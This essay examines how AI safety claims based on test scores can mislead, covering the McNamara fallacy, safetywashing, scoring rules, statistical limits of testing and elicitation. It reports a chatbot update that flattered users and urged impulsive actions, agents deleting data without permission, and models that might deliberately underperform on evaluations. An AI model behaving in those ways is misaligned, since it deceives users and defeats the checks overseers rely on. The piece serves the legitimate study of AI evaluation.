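# Judging AI safety claims that rest on test scores: safetywashing, unmeasured risks and the McNamara fallacy

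## Vouching for safety by measurement, and the McNamara fallacy

An AI safety assurance is a statement, with reasons, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers give these assurances when they release a model, and outside evaluators and regulators also give or endorse them. The reasons are very often test results. An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Critics of using test results to vouch for safety often invoke the McNamara fallacy, the error of basing decisions on whatever is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant or absent.

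### From a test to an assurance

Suppose a developer wants to vouch for how its chatbot treats people in distress. It chooses a risk, such as the model encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts, and builds a test of 500 messages a suicidal user might write, with a rule for marking each reply acceptable or not. The model gives 490 acceptable replies. From that 98% score, the developer infers how the model will behave with the public, and it decides to release the model based on that inference. The numbers are invented, but most assurances that rest on tests follow these steps.

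Only the scoring is strictly measurement. Choosing which risks to test is a judgement about what matters, and a risk that nobody chooses remains unmeasured through the rest of the process. Building the test also introduces distortions. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) objects that researchers often assemble benchmarks from available datasets instead of designing them to test a specific capability. It adds that no dataset could hold every case a system may meet, and calls an imaginary dataset that did so a "benchmark of Babel", after Jorge Luis Borges.

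Careful people most easily go wrong when they infer behaviour in use from a score. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that evaluators can collect a metric consistently and report it accurately, yet still err by treating data gathered for one purpose as evidence for a different claim. The 500 messages are evidence about single replies to single messages. To make a claim about someone who talks to the chatbot every night for a month, evaluators must also assume that good conduct in one reply carries over to a long relationship, and the 98% result doesn't support that assumption. *Reality Check* (2025) says that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking is that it leaves out how people use, interpret and act on a model's output.

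The release decision depends on values as well as facts. The same score, ten bad replies in 500, would hardly matter in a tool that suggests recipe titles but might be intolerable here.

### Yankelovich's four steps

The social scientist Daniel Yankelovich, who had founded a marketing research firm, named the fallacy in "The New Odds", a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. The magazine *Sales Management* carried the argument a month later, and Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the printed wording. Yankelovich described a slide in four steps and passed a verdict on each:

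1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is "ok as far as it goes".
2. Disregard what resists measurement, or give it an arbitrary number. This is "artificial and misleading".
3. Presume that what resists easy measurement is not very important. This is "blindness".
4. Say that it does not exist. This is "suicide".

Yankelovich did not object to measurement itself. The error begins at step two, which treats inventing a number for something as being as bad as leaving it out. Later versions tend to drop this point, but it means that an organisation does not escape the fallacy by assigning a score to everything. O'Mahony (2017), writing on hospital mortality data and targets in Britain's National Health Service, condenses the fallacy to "if it cannot be measured, it is not important". That summarises step three fairly but loses the progression between the steps, which is useful when judging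 a real decision.

Robert McNamara built his reputation at the Ford Motor Company, where he and other wartime analysts, the "Whiz Kids", applied statistics to production, inventory and markets. UnHerd's *How data wrecked American warfare* (2025) recounts Ford's recovery in those years and McNamara's appointment as US Secretary of Defense in 1961. He used similar techniques to track the Vietnam War. According to Jono's newsletter essay *The McNamara Fallacy*, the count of enemy dead became the main measure of progress. Bodies were easier to count than the enemy's morale, political support or resolve, and judged by the numbers, the United States was winning.

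Two anecdotes usually accompany this history. Rufus Phillips's *Why Vietnam Matters* (2008) recounts that McNamara was listing metrics for the war in early 1962 when the Air Force general Edward Lansdale told him to add an "x-factor". McNamara reportedly pencilled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara erased it with a sarcastic remark that it could not be measured. David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) recounts the other anecdote, about Desmond FitzGerald, the number-three man at the CIA, who briefed McNamara every week in 1964. One day FitzGerald told him that most of the statistics were meaningless and that the situation did not smell right. McNamara nodded and never asked FitzGerald to brief him again.

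Yankelovich's own example came from Ford. According to Jono's account of the 1971 article, Yankelovich had given the company research on small cars that combined figures with findings about what such cars meant to people. During assessment, the findings about meaning dropped out, while the less significant demographic figures stayed in.

*Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) applies the four steps to machine-learning benchmarks and calls the result "phantom progress", in which scores rise but real-world performance does not. Many benchmarks use only multiple-choice questions because those are easy to score. Researchers also rank models that propose new materials by how well they predict a material's properties, often without asking whether a chemist could make the material.

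### How it differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Knowledge at Wharton illustrates this with policing. Crime reports can serve a department well when it uses them for diagnosis, such as deciding where to send squad cars. When managers use measurements to reward and punish, people start gaming them. The McNamara fallacy doesn't require gaming, because a decision based on accurate numbers can still go wrong if something important wasn't measured.

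*Building less-flawed metrics* lists the two problems separately among the reasons why metrics fail. The first is the difficulty of finding suitable data, since what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. The second is the perverse incentive that a metric creates. A metric can have both problems. The physicist J. E. Hirsch's index of a scientist's contributions owed its form largely to the citation data already in a database, and scientists could then manipulate it. The body count also had both problems, since it left out morale and many officers believed that their colleagues inflated it.

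The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A developer can guard against Goodhart's law by keeping a test away from the people and processes that train the model, but this does nothing about a harm for which no test exists.

### Three meanings of "cannot be measured"

People who say that a risk "cannot be measured" may mean any of three things.

They may mean that nobody has tested for it yet. This is the easiest case because someone can build the test, and leaving it out of a safety assurance reflects a choice about effort or priorities.

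They may mean that it is hard to put in numbers, like the feelings of Vietnamese villagers or the difference between a respectful chatbot and an ingratiating one. People can observe such things, describe them and disagree about them intelligently, but they have no score that would settle the matter. The sensible response is to let qualitative judgement count in the decision, since forcing a number would repeat Yankelovich's second step.

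Nobody can observe some effects before deployment, because they arise only when large numbers of people use a system for months, for purposes its makers did not foresee. More testing before release helps only a little with these effects. Releasing the system in stages, watching what happens and keeping a way to reverse the decision helps more.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

All three meanings were involved in a release that OpenAI reversed within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company had reviewed the update.

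| Kind of review | What it covers | Outcome for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (on stored datasets, without live users) | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Spot checks by expert testers, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
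| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide or health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test (a small number of users try the new version) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

For its most capable models, OpenAI adds tests for severe harms such as bioweapons. It also has people attack these models to find their faults, which is called red teaming.

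None of these reviews included a deployment evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI was researching two related problems, mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The hands-on testers did not flag sycophancy by name either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company then had to decide whether those subjective concerns justified withholding an update with good scores and satisfied users, and it launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday 28 April began a full rollback, which took about a day.

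The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had introduced a training reward based on the same ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A model trained towards approval will tend to win approval, so this part of the test was poorly suited to revealing sycophancy. To that extent the episode is an example of Goodhart's law, while the missing sycophancy evaluation and the decision to overrule testers are examples of the McNamara fallacy.

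OpenAI's decision followed Yankelovich's steps only part of the way. OpenAI measured what it could, which was harmless. It then set aside the evidence that had no number, although "disregard" is slightly too strong a word because the company considered the testers' unease before overruling it. The presumption that unmeasured things are unimportant is harder to attribute to anyone. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Yet the release process treated problems of this kind as something to track, not as grounds for stopping a launch, so in practice they had very little influence. OpenAI did not take the last step, which is to deny that the unmeasured thing exists, since its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. An organisation can apparently commit much of the fallacy through its procedures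 even when its staff are aware of the unmeasured risk.

Sycophancy was mostly a risk that OpenAI could have tested for but had not. Researchers outside the company had already studied it in language models, and OpenAI began adding evaluations for it after the rollback. The testers' sense that something was off was harder to quantify. Other parts of the problem were hard to detect before release. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse for some users, and Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, observes that testing such a feature requires inventing users who cover the full range of normal use, which is almost impossible to do completely. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen a year earlier.

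OpenAI promised to start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for stopping a launch, and to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give early feedback. The promise about blocking launches directly addresses Yankelovich's second step, but it is hard to hold the company to it because OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, before a launch stops.

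### Whether the testers deserve the credit

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, says the company's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert agrees that researchers tend to trust measurements over gut checks, and that having many measurements can lead them to think the set is complete. But Lambert also notes that models that feel odd are common, and that it can be very hard to work out what, if anything, is wrong with one. If testers often feel that a model is slightly off and the model usually turns out fine, OpenAI's decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

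The reliability of testers' unease as a warning depends heavily on how often they feel it about good updates. In an invented example, five of 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about four of the five. If they also feel uneasy about one in five of the 95 good updates, they raise 23 warnings and are right in four, or about 17%. If they feel uneasy about only one in twenty of the good ones, they raise about nine warnings and are right nearly half the time. OpenAI's account mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, but reports testers' misgivings about only this one. FitzGerald's remark to McNamara has survived through similar selection, since historians have little reason to record the officials who sensed that something was wrong and were mistaken.

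The objection is a strong argument against letting every hunch block a release, but a weaker one against letting a hunch delay it. A delay of some days for a closer look does little harm compared with a bad release to a very large public, and even a warning that proves right one time in six could justify it. The closer look might still have missed the problem, since these testers were complaining about tone and not about sycophancy. Nobody has published a count of how often testers' hunches prove right. Developers could settle much of the argument by logging their testers' misgivings before each launch and comparing them with what followed.

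Anyone who receives a safety assurance based on test scores has three things to check. The first is whether the score measures safety or only general capability, which developers can present as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing. If the score does measure safety, the second is how strongly passing the test supports the claim about behaviour in use. If a company policy or a law bases decisions on test results, the third is which risks those results leave out.

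## Checking whether a safety score measures safety or general capability

A developer can raise many safety scores without doing any safety work, because a larger model trained on more data tends to do better on most kinds of test.

In *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2022) proposed the word by analogy with "greenwashing", for people who misleadingly present their projects as more helpful to AI safety than they are. Other forum writers used it for companies that exaggerate how much safety matters to them. In a research paper also titled *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word for presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Researchers can test for this with data, and the paper measures how far a given benchmark lends itself to it.

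### Measuring the capabilities correlation

The method compares how a group of models rank on capability with how the same models rank on a safety benchmark.

1. Make a table with one row per model and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. These include MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions).
2. Standardise each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates merely because its scores are more spread out.
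3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of 12 weights, with squares adding up to 1, that spreads the models out as much as possible when each model's standardised scores are multiplied by the weights and added up. The resulting sum is the model's capabilities score.
4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the safety scores. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models, and runs from −100% (exactly opposite orders) to 100% (the same order).

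The result is the benchmark's capabilities correlation. An example with five invented models shows the arithmetic in the last step. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | Capabilities score (rank) | Ethics quiz (rank) | Jailbreaks resisted (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −4.0 (1) | 52% (2) | 60% (3) |
| Q | −1.0 (2) | 50% (1) | 75% (5) |
| R | 0.5 (3) | 61% (3) | 40% (1) |
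| S | 2.0 (4) | 70% (5) | 66% (4) |
| T | 4.5 (5) | 68% (4) | 55% (2) |

With n models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1)). For the ethics quiz, the rank differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the squares add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. For jailbreaks, the differences are 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3, so the squares add up to 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, or −30%. The quiz mostly repeats the capability ranking, while the jailbreak test doesn't. Five models are too few to be sure of this, though, because a quiz that ranked them at random would reach 80% or more about one time in fifteen.

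### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues ran the analysis on 26 chat models, which developers had tuned to follow instructions, and separately on 27 base models without that tuning. All were open models of the time, such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen1.5. The first principal component explained 70.8% of the variance in capability results among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models, so within each group one number summarises most of the differences in capability results between models.

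A correlation needs something to compare it with. The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average among the chat models, so a "safety" benchmark at that level is about as close to capability as the capability benchmarks are to each other. The study counts anything under 40% as low. These are some of its results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
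|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages; used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer, over several turns | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
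| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. On the sycophancy and WMDP tests, more capable models did worse.

ETHICS and the sycophancy test may give different results because ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider right, and capable models know more about most things. The sycophancy test measures what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation, and their robustness results show why. ANLI, a set of language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models, and GCG, an automated method for constructing jailbreaks, both test whether a model withstands an adversary, but the correlation with general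 capability was 81.5% for ANLI and −28.4% for GCG.

A benchmark's documentation may not prevent misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a "disambiguated" part in which the text supplies the answer. Its creators included this part for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on the disambiguated part had a capabilities correlation of 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for nevertheless reporting them as a safety metric, citing the company's report on its Gemma models.

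The study's results for MACHIAVELLI, which uses text adventure games to measure power-seeking and other harmful conduct, need caution because two versions of the paper report correlations with opposite signs. In Ren and colleagues' NeurIPS version, the three correlations for chat models run from 46% to 55%, meaning that more capable models behave better. In the longer version, they run from −46% to −53%. The sets of models differ slightly, but the correlations are so close in size that a reversed scoring direction is the more likely explanation. Until someone establishes which direction is right, neither set of correlations supports a claim about power-seeking.

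### How the Brier score hides overconfidence

Sometimes the problem lies in the scoring rule rather than the test questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it gives 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better.

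The Brier score is the sum of two terms. The calibration term is the squared difference between accuracy and stated confidence. The refinement term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which shrinks as a model gets closer to always being right. Both terms are averaged over the confidence levels a model uses, but the two invented models below each use only one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% | 100% |
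| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Calibration term | (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Refinement term | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Model B gets the better score, although only Model A is calibrated. Model B's answers are given with 100% confidence, but one in ten is wrong. A developer that replaced A with B could truthfully report a better score on a well-known calibration metric, even though users would now get wrong answers stated with complete confidence.

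In the 2024 study, chat models' Brier scores on MMLU correlated at 95.5% with plain accuracy. The correlation fell to 20.1% when Ren and colleagues used only the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the Brier score's calibration term. The Brier score misleads when people use it to compare different models, but it still works for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because that model's accuracy stays much the same.

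### What a high or low correlation implies

A benchmark can correlate highly with general capability and still be relevant to safety. A model that knows more medicine may well give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, which is a real improvement for patients. Ren and colleagues accept this, and call it a good outcome when a meaningful safety measure rises with capability. But they argue that if scale will largely solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that scale will not solve.

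That reply suits someone who funds or plans research better than someone who has to judge an assurance. A hospital choosing a chatbot cares whether its answers are safe, and much less whether safety training or the model's size made them so. The correlation matters more when a developer claims progress on safety, or cites a rising score as proof that it takes safety seriously. It also matters when a developer generalises from one score to the whole system. The same growth in capability that raises a TruthfulQA score tends to increase the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures, so reporting only the TruthfulQA score gives a flattering picture of the system's safety.

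A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that awarded points by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero. According to the conference paper, a low correlation may reflect a flawed dataset, such as one too small to detect modest changes. A strongly negative correlation also needs careful interpretation. WMDP biosecurity, at −87.5%, tracks capability about as closely as QuALITY does, but in the opposite direction. That is reasonable for a test of hazardous knowledge, but it means that a weak model can get a good score because it knows little.

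The choice of models also affects the figures. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a forum post summarising the study. A commenter, shash42, objected that more capable models may also have had more safety training, since they tend to be newer. The correlation would then partly reflect what developers did in those years. shash42 added that someone could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation by picking more models with safety training. adamk, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the correlations do not show causation and depend on the models and capability benchmarks chosen, and thought the method makes most sense among models trained in similar ways.

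The study's own data support the objection. For human jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models, so training can change the relationship a great deal. Ren and colleagues see this as an opportunity for researchers to find training methods that make safety improve as capability grows. Because the relationship can change, published correlations also go out of date. According to the forum post, TruthfulQA had seemed less closely tied to scale when models were weaker. A figure from 2024 therefore doesn't settle what a benchmark measures now, but it is a reason to check the benchmark again on current models.

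A second commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure how much the scores vary. If a set of models scored between 90.0% and 90.5% in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but nobody could advertise a half-point difference as a large safety gain. adamk largely conceded the point.

The argument is also deliberately limited to benchmarks on which researchers try to get better scores. The forum post excludes "diagnostic" tests of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, for example, ought to track capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, similarly notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful designs that GPT-2 cannot.

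Ren and colleagues want new safety benchmarks to report how strongly their scores correlate with general capabilities, and want researchers to design benchmarks that separate the two. Both steps would improve measurement, but neither would help with a risk that has no benchmark. The study leaves out several areas, including transparency and trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), because they lacked well-established benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also want measurement to replace the abstract arguments that have guided much safety research, though they accept that speculation can help to identify future risks. Their results show that such arguments are a poor guide to these correlations. But argument may be the only way to assess a risk that nobody can test yet, and dismissing the risk for that reason would be the McNamara fallacy.

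### Agent benchmarks in 2026

Developers now sell many models as agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels 571 stored records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches).

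About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch them all, so it would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but still had an F1 of only 0.702.

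The scoring rule also changed how closely R-Judge seemed to track capability. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of safe records a model correctly recognises, had a correlation of only 0.16. Specificity has the opposite weakness, since a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, just as a refusal does. The score alone doesn't show whether a model was unwilling or unable to complete the task. Of the 18 models that completed all three of the most widely run benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89) but the worst specificity on R-Judge (0.04), so a buyer could rank it the safest or the least safe of the group depending on which score they used.

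Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can produce a false pattern. Across seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the 18-model result is unstable, since removing a single developer's models could shift it to between −0.22 and +0.39.

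### Whether tests of the same concept agree

A score can be independent of capability and still measure something other than its label suggests. A test's construct validity is how well it measures the concept it is said to measure. Social scientists check this partly by asking whether tests of the same concept agree with one another and agree less with tests of different concepts.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It dropped eight benchmarks from the main analysis, four because the leading models hardly differed from the middling ones and four because formatting problems distorted the rankings. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked the models in broadly similar orders. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, and for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe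 content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. The main patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so they are not specific to the models in the 2024 safetywashing study.

Weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as bias may have several distinct sides, and two sound tests could each measure a different one. Even so, a good result on one bias benchmark is weak evidence of how the model would do on another. Using the same kind of scoring predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than testing the same concept did.

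BBQ-accuracy, the share of BBQ questions that a model answers correctly, is the clearest case of a misleading label. Developers present it as a measure of bias, but its ranking of the models was closer to the reasoning benchmarks' rankings than to those of the other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons poorly, so better reasoning would raise the score without any change in the model's bias. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for recent commercial models.

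### Questions to ask about a safety score

The most useful question for a developer is what the score would have been without the safety work. To answer it well, the developer should compare the same model before and after that work and include capability results to show that little else changed. If the developer is comparing a new model with an older one, it should give the benchmark's capabilities correlation across a named set of recent models; seven models are too few.

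It also helps to compare the reported score with that of a useless system, such as one that refuses everything on a refusal test or raises an alarm every time on a detection test. If the scores are close, the developer should report separately how often the model lets something harmful through and how often it blocks something harmless. For agents, the developer should also separate refusals from failed attempts.

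A claim about a broad concept, such as fairness or honesty, needs results from at least two benchmarks, preferably with different formats. If the results conflict, the developer should narrow its claim to the behaviour that each benchmark tests. When a developer reports better safety scores for a new model, the reader should ask for its results on the tests where more capable models have tended to do worse, including those for sycophancy and hazardous knowledge.

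## Checking what a passed safety test shows

Passing a safety test may prove little even if the test measures safety well, with scores that have a low correlation with capabilities and a sensible scoring rule. Evaluators see only a sample of a system's behaviour, under conditions they chose, and have to infer the rest.

### What a thousand trials without a failure can show

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 acceptable replies in 1,000 trials. Its failure rate need not be zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

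(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in the test, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3%. If people used the chatbot a million times a day (an invented figure), a test with no failures would be compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures a day.

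The bound shrinks slowly as the number of trials grows. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), a post from an AI evaluation organisation, asks whether an evaluation could support a guarantee that a bad outcome is "less likely than 1 in 10000" in normal use. That would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing that a service with a million daily uses fails less than once a day on average would take about three million. Trials on this scale are practical when a program can score single replies, but much less so when each trial is a day-long task or an expert has to read every answer.

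### When the trials do not resemble real use

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Fifty prompts, each reworded in twenty ways, make 1,000 trials, but they provide much less information than 1,000 separate prompts.

It also assumes that the trials come from the same mix of situations as real use, which is a more serious problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model that gets 60% of a test set right will probably do about as well on further questions from that set. Real tasks, however, do not come from a standard set. A test with no failures on single questions therefore sets no bound on failures in long conversations, yet 68% of the 210 benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* rely on single exchanges.

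Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that agents widen the gap. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. An agent in that situation has to work through emails, chat messages and files, and may have to infer the fact that matters. It then acts by running commands instead of picking a listed answer. These tests also depend on the model's ability to report accurately how it would behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and that it is not yet settled how well answers predict behavior.

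Developers can narrow the gap by taking test items from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a simulation built from 54,218 past tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI removed the final turn of each conversation, had Astra produce a new one, and used another model to imitate the tools. An automated monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, which is 0.063% of tasks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 flags on the same tasks.

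OpenAI also checked the simulation's realism by asking a model to pick the genuine record from each pair. The model wrongly picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. The simulation gives much better evidence about real use than a set of invented questions, but the count includes only what the monitor noticed. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, and the company warns that outside customers use the model differently.

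### Finding an ability and ruling one out

Barnett and Thiergart's argument centers on an asymmetry inherent in tests of ability. When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and attempts they gave it. Elicitation is the effort to draw an ability out of a model, including through better prompts, repeated attempts, further training and scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan and use tools.

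A model's test score can depend heavily on its scaffolding. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Barnett and Thiergart recount that when another project gave the same model new scaffolding, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. It would therefore have been wrong to call the model harmless because of the first score.

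Newer models show the same effect. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 63% with one harness (the software connecting the model to the test) and 99% with another.

To test for misuse, evaluators need to get more out of a model than an attacker could, but they don't need to find the limit of what it can do. They may have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training or the chance to train the model for the dangerous task. Those advantages largely disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think this approach could work in principle but that evaluations at the time fell well short, especially against well-resourced states. They are more pessimistic about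 a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, since it might use abilities that evaluators never found or deliberately do badly on the test.

The conclusion that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities is right if a limit means a guarantee. But failing to elicit an ability is still evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger the harder people have tried. It is reasonable to act as if a model can't do a task if several skilled teams have trained it for that task and further effort no longer raises its score, but not if someone has only spent an afternoon prompting it. A developer that reports the absence of a dangerous ability should therefore say who tried to elicit it, for how long and with what tools, and whether the scores were still rising when they stopped. The developer should also date the result, because someone may later build better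 scaffolding.

### Which risks the benchmarks look for

However well evaluators elicit an ability, they have to think of testing for it first. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* sorts its 210 benchmarks by how well people already understood the risk:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Risks already known and specified, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 |
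| New forms of a known kind of risk, for example by varying prompts automatically | 33 |
| Problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers seldom check | 5 |
| Wholly unforeseen risks | 2 |

The review describes its counts as indicative, but small errors would hardly change an imbalance this large. Testing mostly for known risks is sensible, since those are the harms that people have suffered or can describe. But a pass only lets a developer say that it found no sign of certain named harms, which is a narrower claim than saying that the system is safe.

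The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail rates. Such a rate gives a mild insult the same weight as useful help with an attack. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. The review proposes a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

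Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category. The review applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic. It takes refusal rates from one benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the four printed results don't follow from the inputs, as the last column shows.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result, per million queries | Recomputed, per million queries |
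|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,014 |

For violence, (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, not the printed 0.0115. For sexual content, (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is about 0.009, not 0.0012. The errors reverse the order of the two largest categories, so a developer that relied on the printed figures would work on violence first instead of sexual content. The general argument still holds because all four refusal rates are above 80%, yet the expected number of unrefused requests differs across categories by a factor of about 800.

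The formula is still crude. It counts every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and it assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts. It also leaves out severity, and one harmful reply about self-harm may matter more than many about sex.

A second calculation in the review estimates the potential harm from inadequate replies to US teenagers about suicide attempts, and also accounts for severity and the size of each service's audience. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated monthly harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol. The review assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of this use and Claude 3%. These are rough estimates of exposure, not counts of injured people.

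### When a model recognises the test

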